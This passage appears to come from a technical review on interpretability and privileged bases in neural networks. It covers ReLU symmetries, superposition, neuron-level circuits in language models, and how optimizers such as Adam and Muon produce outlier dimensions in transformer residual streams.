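| Swap | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | Yes, by swapping back |
| Multiply by 2 and 3 | (2, −3) | (2, 0) | Yes, by dividing by 2 and 3 |
| Rotation | (−0.2, −1.4) | (0, 0) | No |

After the rotation, both neurons are inactive, so every choice of outgoing weights gives 0 instead of 3. Adding a constant 3 would correct the output for this input but make it wrong for the input (0, 0), where it should be 0.

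Geometrically, a ReLU layer is linear except where one of its coordinates crosses zero, and the network's output bends there. In the toy network, the bends lie along the lines $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_1 = -x_2$. The rotation moves them to $x_2 = -7x_1$ and $x_1 = 7x_2$, and no change to the next layer's weights can move them back.

For ReLU, the allowed changes also determine the axes. Godfrey and colleagues prove that if every reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons maps a finite set of rays to itself, each ray must lie along a neuron's axis, in either direction. Rescaling can turn any other ray into infinitely many different ones. For example, it can turn the direction (1, 1) into (2, 1), (3, 1) and so on, so no finite set containing (1, 1) maps to itself under every rescaling.

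This proof doesn't carry over to GELU layers, whose only symmetries are reorderings of the neurons. For example, reordering leaves the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged, even though this direction mixes all the neurons equally. The symmetries alone therefore don't single out the neurons in a GELU layer. The neurons are special because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately.

The layer applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, not to a mixture such as 0.6 of one neuron plus 0.8 of another, so nothing in the architecture distinguishes that mixture from one in slightly different proportions. The mixture is still a definite direction, which we can track if someone reorders the neurons, and it may carry a concept.

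Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on small image classifiers. They changed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random reorderings combined with rescalings, which the later layers can undo exactly.

### Nonlinear layers without neurons

A nonlinearity doesn't have to single out neurons. Zhao and colleagues list radial activation functions, which multiply the whole vector by a number that depends only on its length:

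$$\sigma(z) = f(\lVert z \rVert)\, z$$

Suppose the nonlinearity only rescales its input by a factor that depends on the input's length, so that $\sigma(z) = f(\lVert z \rVert)\,z$. A rotation $R$ leaves the length unchanged, so $\sigma(Rz) = f(\lVert z \rVert)\,Rz = R\,\sigma(z)$, and $\sigma$ commutes with every rotation. The coordinates of such a layer are therefore as arbitrary as those of a linear layer.

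Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, uses this freedom to diagonalize weight matrices. If the layers on both sides of a weight matrix have radial activations, we can rotate both until the matrix is diagonal without changing the function the network computes. Each coordinate then connects to just one coordinate in the next layer. Bird concludes that individual neurons come from the choice of activation function and are not inherent to neural networks.

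Standard transformers don't use radial activations in their MLPs, so their neurons do have a privileged basis.

### A definite axis can still stand for several concepts

The commutation argument supports the claim that the architecture determines the neuron axes, up to order and scale, but not the claim that each neuron stands for one concept. Elhage and colleagues explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

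Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons, and French text produces the activations (1, 0), computer code produces (0, 1), and chess notation produces (0.7, 0.7). Neuron 1 responds to both French and chess, and neuron 2 to both code and chess, so both are polysemantic even though their axes are well defined. Reordering or rescaling the neurons cannot produce one that responds only to chess.

This is a case of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Two neurons provide only two axes, so at least one of three features has to be a mixture of neurons. Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they could also occur in a layer with enough neurons for all its features if training didn't line the features up with the axes.

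To show how superposition arises, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a final ReLU. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

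The pentagon's angles determine how much its features interfere with each other. If one feature is active with value 1, projecting onto the five directions gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for the active feature and zero for the others. But if two features that aren't neighbours are both active with value 1, the projection for each is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which becomes zero after the subtraction and ReLU. The projection for the inactive feature between them is 0.62, which becomes 0.31. The network's output therefore includes a feature that is absent and neither of the two that are present.

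Such collisions are rare if the features are sparse. If each of the five features is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 8% of inputs. If each is active on 50%, that rises to 81%. Superposition is therefore useful for rare features but not for common ones.

The two-dimensional layer in this experiment has no nonlinearity of its own, so the pentagon could be at any angle. Superposition is therefore possible with or without a privileged basis. The number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of neurons can represent far more features than it has neurons, as long as few features are active at once.

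It isn't clear how far the toy model describes large language models, because nobody has a list of their true features to check against. Polysemantic neurons are certainly common in them, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, still calls polysemanticity a pervasive challenge in state-of-the-art models. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) extend the idea from activations to weights. They consider the resulting interference a central obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general, rather than its behaviour on one example.

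### Two early tests that seemed to disagree

Researchers were arguing about whether neurons mean more than other directions before anyone had demonstrated superposition in a toy model. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* compared the top-scoring images for neurons and for other directions by eye. It found no difference on handwritten digits, or on ImageNet photographs with AlexNet, an early image classifier. As the paper notes, top-scoring images don't explain how the layer behaves on the rest of the data.

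Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual inspection with a score. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled more than a thousand concepts, such as objects, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. A unit in a convolutional layer, the type of layer that AlexNet uses, produces a coarse map of where in the image it is active. For each unit, the procedure was as follows:

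1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds only 0.5% of the time over the whole collection.
2. Mark the image regions where the unit exceeds that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled by the area that is either marked or labelled.
4. Count the unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if this ratio is above 0.04.

The layer's overall score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

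They applied this to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, in a version trained to recognise places, and then to random rotations of the same activations. The rotated axes had 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions, as the earlier paper suggested, the number of unique detectors should have stayed about the same.

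The rotation doesn't destroy any information, because the next step can rotate the activations back. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, tested this by retraining the top layers of an AlexNet. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. The paper also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on places and the other on ImageNet objects, and interpretability dropped in both.

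These rotations change only the axes along which AlexNet's activations are measured. They are not symmetries of its weights, because its ReLU layers rule them out. The experiment shows that the network's own axes match human concepts better than random ones do.

The two studies disagree mainly because they measured different things. In the extended study, some rotated axes look like detectors of a concept, such as heads, when judged by their top images, but match that concept poorly over the whole dataset. The images that score highest along any direction probably do so for similar reasons, so they tend to look alike. A direction can therefore have consistent top images and still respond at moderate levels to many different things.

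Bau and colleagues' result is limited because random directions are a weak baseline. In a 256-dimensional space, a random direction mixes nearly all the units, each with a typical weight of about 1/16. Neurons can easily be more interpretable than such mixtures and still be less interpretable than carefully chosen directions, such as those sparse autoencoders try to find.

### Does the nonlinearity cause the alignment?

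Bau and colleagues showed that the neuron axes are better than random ones, but not why. If the coordinatewise nonlinearity is responsible, the advantage should disappear where that nonlinearity is absent. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the rotation experiment on three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The first was a standard ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the output of each residual block. The second was a ResNet-50 retrained without those ReLUs, and the third was a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point.

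In the standard ResNet-50, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units, as in AlexNet. In the modified ResNet-50 it made no difference, and in the ConvNeXt it increased the number. The two models without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units on any axes. Removing the nonlinearity therefore removed the neurons' advantage, but it didn't make every direction as interpretable as a neuron had been.

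In earlier experiments, Bird (2025) varied the activation function more directly. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* describes small autoencoders, networks that compress images and then reconstruct them, trained with activation functions that act along chosen directions instead of the usual coordinate axes. In the main example, a layer of 24 neurons had a tanh acting along 48 such directions. Bird swept a cone through the planes between pairs of these directions and counted how many activations fell inside it. After training, the activations clustered around these directions, or directly opposite or between them, and not around the standard axes. They showed no such pattern before training.

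Another study, Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compares the ordinary tanh with a radial version:

$$\text{ordinary: } \tanh(z_i) \text{ for each } i \qquad\qquad \text{radial: } \tanh(\lVert z \rVert)\,\frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

The ordinary tanh and the radial tanh give identical results for any vector on an axis and differ only away from the axes. With each function, Bird trained five autoencoders on small photographs, keeping everything else the same. With the ordinary tanh, the activations gathered into narrow beams, many along the axes. The number of data points close to the planes between axes rose from about 2,000 early in training to about 200,000 at the end. With the radial tanh, it stayed at about 2,000. Leaky ReLU and its radial version gave similar results.

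In both studies, Bird measured a layer that comes before any activation function, so the clusters can't be a direct result of tanh squashing the activations into a box. Training must have moved the weights so that the activations lined up with the later nonlinearity.

These networks are tiny, with 18 or 24 neurons in the layer that Bird measured, and the training setup deliberately excludes other influences on the axes, such as normalization and Adam. That makes the causal claim convincing for these networks, but we can't infer much from it about how strong the effect is in a large transformer. The radial networks, especially deeper ones, also formed some clusters, but these mostly pointed in directions unrelated to the axes. Bird attributes some faint axis-aligned spots in the radial plots to the plotting method, since they still appeared when the measurement axes were rotated. Clustering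 along an axis also doesn't show that a neuron has a clear meaning, although the earlier study found some neurons that matched a single category of image.

### Small circuits of neurons in a language model

In most recent work on language models, researchers have assumed that neurons are a poor unit of explanation. Arora and colleagues argue that part of the evidence for this view came from measuring the wrong coordinates. Earlier comparisons of neurons with sparse autoencoders often used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after its last matrix had mixed the neurons together. Those are residual-stream coordinates, and no nonlinearity acts on them individually.

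The main test uses Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, and a benchmark on subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The benchmark has four sentence templates, each with 300 pairs of singular and plural examples for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it. A circuit here is a set of neurons or other units that together produce the behaviour.

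To find a circuit, they estimate how much each unit contributes to the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect verb, and keep the units that contribute most. They then replace the activations of all other units with their averages. Faithfulness is the share of the original gap that remains, so 1 is ideal. They also do the reverse, replacing the circuit's activations with their averages and keeping everything else. Ideally the gap then falls to 0, which shows that nothing important lies outside the circuit.

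Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates with the same performance. The factor was also about 100 in Google's Gemma 2 2B, and the larger Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern.

Rescaling a neuron changes its activation and its gradient by reciprocal factors, so its estimated contribution stays the same, and reordering the neurons only changes their labels. Neither affects the size of a neuron circuit. Rotating the residual stream preserves the total contribution of the output coordinates but redistributes it among them, so the number of output coordinates in a circuit depends partly on the axes in which the weights are stored. The factor of 100 in this comparison shows that those axes are a bad choice, but other descriptions of the MLP's output might need fewer parts.

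Sparse autoencoders offer another description of that output, and how neurons compared with autoencoder features depended on how Arora and colleagues estimated the contributions. They first used Integrated Gradients, a standard method that averages the gradient over several steps between a unit's activation on one sentence and its activation on the contrasting one. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. The difference disappeared when they switched to RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for the given input and needs one gradient calculation instead of ten. About 200 neurons gave near-perfect results on both tests.

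RelP helped the autoencoders less, slightly improving circuits built from those trained on MLP outputs and not improving circuits built from those trained on the residual stream. Autoencoders might do better again with a different method, so the comparison is between combinations of units and methods. It still shows that neuron circuits don't have to be much larger than autoencoder circuits. Neurons also have the advantage of being the model's own activations, whereas an autoencoder only approximates them and leaves an error that researchers have to account for.

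Two hundred is a tiny share of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, especially since the count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units. But a small circuit doesn't imply that each neuron in it has one meaning. A neuron could matter for verb agreement and also for fifty unrelated tasks, and a test on verb agreement wouldn't reveal the other tasks.

The neurons' strongest examples are not all equally easy to interpret. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, which is what the task requires. One in layer 19 has negative activations on plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positive activations on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "to be able to". Its automatically generated description mentions only the Portuguese word "podem" for the positive side and "direct references to objects or concepts" for the negative side, so a reader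 relying on it would miss the neuron's role in the task. In a gated layer like Llama's, flipping the neuron's sign would exchange the two sides, but no symmetry would turn them into a single theme.

For their experiment on state capitals, Arora and colleagues used the chat version of the model. The circuit for "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" had 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing one neuron in layer 23 usually switched the answer from the capital to the state.

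This is good causal evidence that some neurons have specific roles, but the researchers chose those 23 by hand, and the other 234 have no comparable explanation. They also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions, because these didn't seem to carry information about the task. The connections are even harder to interpret. In the verb-agreement test, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

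## Why do trained transformers favour some residual-stream coordinates that the architecture treats alike?

The researcher Tim Dettmers found that a few residual-stream coordinates in large trained transformers hold values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate does. These coordinates are known as outlier dimensions. They are surprising because we can rotate the residual stream without changing the model's function, apart from details of the normalization, so we might expect all its coordinates to hold values of similar size.

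A vector in the residual stream could be large for many reasons, but it is harder to explain why it would lie along a coordinate axis. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a vector of length 100 that points in a random direction changes a typical coordinate by only about 100/√1,280 ≈ 2.8. A vector with most of its length in one coordinate must point almost exactly along that coordinate's axis, which hardly ever happens by chance. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah inferred that something in the model or its training breaks the symmetry, and tried to identify it.

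### How kurtosis reveals special axes

We could simply count large values, but the count depends on an arbitrary threshold. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah therefore also used kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails. For one token's vector $h$, whose $d$ coordinates have the average $\mu$, it is

$$\text{kurtosis}(h) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - \mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - \mu)^2\right)^2}$$

The fourth power gives extreme values a large influence. Samples from a Gaussian (a bell curve) have a kurtosis of about 3, and there is an argument that a stream without special axes should have the same value:

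1. If no axis is special, the direction of each feature is random relative to the axes.
2. We can generate a random direction by drawing every coordinate from the same Gaussian and rescaling the result. This works because a cloud of such points looks the same from every angle, which isn't true of most other distributions.
3. The coordinates of each feature's direction therefore look like Gaussian samples.
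4. The activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. Sums of scaled Gaussian variables are also Gaussian, so the coordinates of the activation vector should have a kurtosis of about 3, averaged over many tokens.

For example, suppose 1,279 coordinates of a vector are Gaussian samples with variance 1 and the last coordinate is 20. The kurtosis is then about 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the coordinates, changing a typical one by about 0.56, and the kurtosis falls to about 3. The rotation doesn't change the vector's length, so the test detects how the vector lies relative to the axes.

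A kurtosis well above 3 is therefore good evidence of special axes, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule them out. If every coordinate held exactly one concept, and the activations of all these concepts followed the same Gaussian, every axis would have a clear meaning but the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah mention this exception but think it unlikely, because many features seem to be sparse, meaning they are zero on most inputs. The test also can't show what a coordinate contains, because one huge value raises the kurtosis whether or not it carries a concept.

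### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Their main model had 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. They ran it on about 131,000 tokens and looked for coordinates that ever held a value above 6 or below −6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of these, and the number grew with depth. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the activations.

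LayerNorm depends on the axes because it subtracts the mean and applies a separate gain to each coordinate, but this dependence is not needed to produce the outliers. A model was trained with a version of RMSNorm that does neither and has only one learned scale for the whole vector, which makes every rotation of the stream an exact symmetry. The model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

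Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested rounding as another cause. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small number's precision. A model might avoid this by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah rotated the weights of the trained RMSNorm model. Its loss, about 3.02, changed much less than it varies between models trained from different random seeds, so the trained model's performance evidently doesn't depend on its particular axes, even with rounding.

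Rounding could still affect the gradients during training, so they also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer used the same rotation to read from the stream and reversed it to write back, so all the layers worked in one set of coordinates while the stream used another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared the same coordinates.

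Both models ended with nearly the same loss as the original, and the kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3 in both. But in the shared-rotation model, the rotated vectors entering the MLPs were about as heavy-tailed as in the original. In the model with independent rotations, those vectors had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in the early layers.

The outliers therefore follow the axes in which the layers store their weights, not those in which the stream adds up their outputs. This is strong evidence against the rounding explanation. Large outliers also seem to require many layers using the same coordinates, since each layer alone has only a small effect.

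This left the optimizer, the rule that changes the weights during training. Adam, the usual choice for language models, sets a separate step size for each weight, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively considered it the most likely remaining cause. They had reached this view by elimination, without training a model with any other optimizer, and an unidentified mechanism could also have contributed.

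### Replacing Adam

In 2024, two researchers tested whether the optimizer causes this preference, using a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple synthetic children's stories. They trained the same model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. SGD is an equivariant optimizer: if we rotate the starting weights, the whole course of training rotates with them. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout training with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which was practical only because the model is so small.

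This shows that the choice of optimizer caused the outliers in that model. It doesn't show which property of Adam was responsible, because SGD also lacks Adam's adaptive step sizes and follows a much longer training path. It leaves open whether Adam is the only cause in larger models with other designs.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) separated Adam's adaptive step sizes from the choice of axes. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. The step sizes still adapt, but along axes unrelated to those of the weights. The researchers compared optimizers on a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters. Lower perplexity means better text prediction.

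| Optimizer | Normalization | Attention | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One scale | Softmax-1 | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, another adaptive optimizer | One scale | Softmax-1 | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | One scale | Softmax-1 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer | One scale | Softmax-1 | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One scale | Softmax-1 | 3.0 | 26.8 |
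| OrthoAdam | One gain per coordinate | Softmax-1 | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | One scale | Ordinary softmax | 323.0 | 27.3 |

With a single normalization scale and a modified softmax, OrthoAdam removed the outliers with almost no increase in perplexity. In this setup, adaptive step sizes therefore produce outliers only when they line up with the axes of the weights. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, switching to both OrthoAdam and the modified softmax lowered the kurtosis of all tokens after the first from 351.9 to 3.0.

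The last two rows show that OrthoAdam didn't help when each coordinate had its own normalization gain, as in most current models. The kurtosis was higher than the 230.4 that Kaul and colleagues measured with ordinary Adam and the same normalization. We can fold the gains into other weights after training, but during training each gain is a separate parameter for one coordinate. In these experiments, either Adam or the separate gains alone were enough to produce outliers, which explains why Elhage, Lasenby and Olah still saw them after removing the gains.

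The effect of softmax is harder to explain. An ordinary attention head's weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, and heads often put most of the weight on the first token. Softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator, so a head can attend to almost nothing. Kaul and colleagues regard the first token's dominance and the outlier dimensions as unrelated problems. In their GPT-2-style model with 60 million parameters, OrthoAdam alone cut the kurtosis of later tokens from 77.9 to 10.6 but left that of the first token at 260.8. In a Llama-2-style model, however, OrthoAdam alone barely changed the kurtosis of later tokens (from 170.0 to 169.5), while OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together reduced it to 6.9.

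Softmax acts on attention scores, not on individual coordinates of the residual stream, so it could explain why the first token's vector is so long but not why that vector lies along an axis. The kurtosis argument implies that something in those models still set the axes apart from other directions after OrthoAdam removed Adam's bias towards them.

### How the architecture contributes

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) found that changing the architecture can remove most of the outliers even with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The paper uses a different kurtosis, calculated from the typical size of each coordinate over many tokens. It is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and can rise to the number of coordinates, so the paper's figures aren't comparable with those above.

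They first confirmed that the type of normalization made little difference. Kurtosis was highest with a version that has no learned gains. They then removed the usual normalization layers and compensated by shrinking what each layer adds to the stream and controlling the size of the attention scores. At 1.2 billion parameters, this design matched the standard one's perplexity of 13.9, with kurtosis up to 10,000 times lower. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis averaged across layers exceeded 600 with the standard design but stayed below 10 with the new one. Training at this size used only 6 billion tokens, far fewer than usual.

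An identity from the same paper helps to explain how the architecture can matter without favouring an axis. Let $X$ hold the activations of $n$ tokens in $d$ coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1, and let $K$ be this version of kurtosis. Then

$$n^2 d\,K + \sum_{i \neq j} (X^\top X)_{ij}^2 \;=\; \sum_{\alpha, \beta} (XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

The right side contains only dot products between the vectors of different tokens (or of a token with itself), so rotating the stream doesn't change it. A rotation can only change how the total is split between the two terms on the left. For a single token with the vector (√2, 0), $K$ is 2 and the equation is 4 + 0 = 4. If we rotate the vector by 45 degrees to (1, 1), $K$ falls to 1 and the equation becomes 2 + 2 = 4.

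The right side is large when a layer receives similar vectors for different tokens. In the standard 1.2-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues found the highest kurtosis, above 1,000, in the layer with the most similar inputs, where average similarity peaked above 0.8. Kurtosis and similarity also rose and fell together during training. A plausible reading is that the architecture influences the size of the component that tokens share, while the optimizer influences whether that component lies along an axis. Consistent with this, He and colleagues report that the link between similarity and kurtosis depends on whether the optimizer adapts to each weight separately.

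Several results tie the outliers to the optimizer's step sizes. Lower learning rates produced smaller outliers. So did a larger value of Adam's $\epsilon$, a constant in the denominator of its update:

$$\text{step} = -\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $m$ and $v$ are running averages of a weight's gradient and squared gradient. When $\epsilon$ is large compared with $\sqrt{v}$, differences in $v$ between weights matter less, and Adam behaves more like SGD. At 7 billion parameters, raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ brought the standard design's peak kurtosis below 10, but the model learned much more slowly.

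He and colleagues also tested SOAP, an optimizer that applies Adam along axes it learns from the gradients. In a standard 125-million-parameter model, SOAP reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. Combining SOAP with the new architecture gave a kurtosis of 1.2. In a third design, whose attention layers have an extra gate, SOAP only reduced kurtosis from 28.8 to 16.7. He and colleagues attribute the extreme outliers in large language models to an interaction between the usual normalization and optimizers that adapt to each weight separately.

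Other parts of the architecture may matter too. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared ordinary transformers with models that use linear attention, which replaces the softmax with an operation that takes less compute. Kurtosis within individual channels was below 10 in the linear models, while the ordinary transformers had spikes above 30. But those spikes were mainly in the attention projections, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether the residual stream favours some coordinates.

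### Larger models and Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer, adapts its steps along the main directions of each weight matrix's gradient instead of entry by entry (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). Rotating the residual stream rotates those directions too, so Muon has no built-in preference for the coordinate axes. A version of Muon was used to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, so alternatives to Adam are no longer confined to small experiments.

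*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct test of whether outliers are avoidable. The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with three changes: the Muon optimizer, a normalization with a single scale, and an extra learned matrix that redistributes the embeddings' magnitudes over the coordinates. The model's excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model trained with Adam.

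Muon alone doesn't fully explain this. The project's code repository, *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), lists smaller runs on 100 billion tokens, including one that used Muon without Adam but made neither of the other changes. Its excess kurtosis was 361.35, which is 80% lower than with Adam but still very high. This is consistent with the OrthoAdam experiments, in which separate normalization gains maintained the outliers even after the optimizer had changed.

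Developers usually combine Muon with Adam, using Adam for the embeddings and other weights that Muon isn't designed for. The embeddings write directly to the residual stream, so Adam's updates can still favour the coordinate axes there. A model trained with Muon may therefore still have outlier dimensions.

Not every optimizer that works along rotated axes reduces outliers. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and measured the ratio of the largest value in each vector to the median. Higher learning rates increased this ratio for all six optimizers. Muon had the lowest ratios, but Shampoo, which also works in rotated coordinates, had the highest. An earlier study by He and colleagues found the opposite with a close relative of Shampoo. The two studies used different architectures and measures, and Vlassis and colleagues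 examined only the end of the network, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

Changing the optimizer late in training seems to help much less. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) switched from AdamW to Muon for a vision model that already had large outliers, and most of the outliers remained. We would expect this, because an optimizer that doesn't favour the axes wouldn't specifically move a large vector away from one. But they measured coordinates inside the feed-forward layers, where the nonlinearity gives the axes a special role anyway. In language models, *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports lower activation kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks, but slightly higher kurtosis on at least one other.

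### Do concepts lie on the favoured axes?

All these experiments concern the size of the values along an axis, which doesn't establish whether the axis represents a concept.

Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier dimensions don't represent any meaningful feature, because the same coordinates are large whatever the text. *TWEO* (2026) similarly concludes that extreme outliers are artifacts of training that don't depend on the data, based on tests on a small Qwen model that separate the effects of the trained weights, the embeddings and the input. But a coordinate that is always large can still carry information in its smaller variations. For example, if it were always 98 on questions and 102 on statements, it would distinguish the two perfectly.

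A single axis can also acquire a recognisable role. In one GPT-2-sized model with 768 coordinates, a vector along coordinate 275 made the model predict tokens at roughly their overall frequencies in the training text, which is a sensible guess when the context gives no useful information. Coordinate 275 acquired this role by chance, because the random initial embedding of "the", a very common token, had its most extreme value there, and feedback in the first few training steps amplified it. The direction that best reproduced the frequencies also involved other axes, with about half of its magnitude in coordinate 275 and about a quarter in each of two others.

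de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested for alignment with concepts more systematically. They used 12 language models from six families and several kinds of target, including whether a sentence is grammatical and how pleasant people consider a word. For each target, they found the single coordinate of the stream that correlated best with it on one part of the data, then measured the correlation on another part. They repeated this after random rotations of the activations, and after a rotation that they had optimized to give the highest score.

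The models' own axes did slightly better than random ones. The average advantage in correlation ranged from 0.018 for syntax to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people perceive a word's meaning through each sense. For each kind of linguistic target, at least 9 of the 12 models showed this advantage. When the targets were the coordinates of another language model, the average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 on random ones. But the optimized rotation beat the original axes in all 12 models on every target. The paper uses the term "partially canonical" because the axes aren't arbitrary but are far from the best ones for these concepts.

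Correlation doesn't depend on a coordinate's scale, but a coordinate that varies far more than the rest could still bias a comparison between the original axes and randomly rotated ones. The rotation mixes that coordinate into all the others, so every rotated axis partly tracks it. The original axes keep it separate, so they could score better even if no concept lies along them. de Varda and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out the first token, whose vector is often extremely long, but that doesn't remove outlier dimensions at other tokens. Scaling all coordinates to equal variance before rotating them would be a stricter test.

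The timing supports the view that training causes this preference. The study compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed and training-data order, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the original axes had an average advantage of 0.003, statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the end it was 0.014, and the largest increase came after about 60 billion tokens. One possible explanation, which the study suggests but does not test, is that Adam lets some coordinates receive most of their input from a few MLP neurons, and that these coordinates inherit the neurons' meanings.

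*Contravariance Theory* (2026) takes the opposing view that transformers have privileged axes in their MLP and attention branches but not in the residual stream. Its argument is that only linear maps connect the layers to the stream, which doesn't rule out a preference that comes from the optimizer. The disagreement also matters little in practice, since a difference of about 0.02 in correlation is easy to miss. A researcher looking for a concept in the residual stream would do slightly better starting from a single coordinate than from a random direction, but much better starting from a direction chosen to fit the concept.

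## How does Adam detect a choice of axes that the loss cannot?

Adam scales each weight's step by the size of that weight's recent gradients. Rotating the axes mixes the weights, which changes the sizes of their gradients even when the loss (the error that training reduces) stays the same. Gradient descent doesn't do this scaling, so its path rotates with the axes.

### The two update rules

The gradient $g$ lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight. Gradient descent moves the weights $w$ against it, with a learning rate $\eta$:

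$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g$$

Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and it squares and divides each coordinate separately:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1 - \beta_1)\, g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1 - \beta_2)\, g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\hat m = m/(1 - \beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v = v/(1 - \beta_2^t)$ at step $t$, where the divisions correct for the averages starting at zero. On the first step, $\hat m$ is $g$ and $\hat v$ is $g^2$, so Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its absolute value. Every weight whose gradient is well above $\epsilon$ in absolute value therefore moves by almost exactly $\eta$, up or down.

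Suppose there are two weights, the gradient is (3, 1) and $\eta$ is 0.1. The table compares the first step along the original axes with the first step along axes rotated by 45 degrees.

| | Gradient | Gradient descent's step | Adam's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | (3, 1) | (−0.3, −0.1) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| Rotated axes | (2.83, −1.41) | (−0.283, 0.141) | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| Rotated step, converted back to the original axes | (3, 1) | (−0.3, −0.1) | (−0.141, 0) |

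Gradient descent takes the same step in both cases. Adam's two steps are equally long but point in different directions, one diagonally and the other along the first axis.

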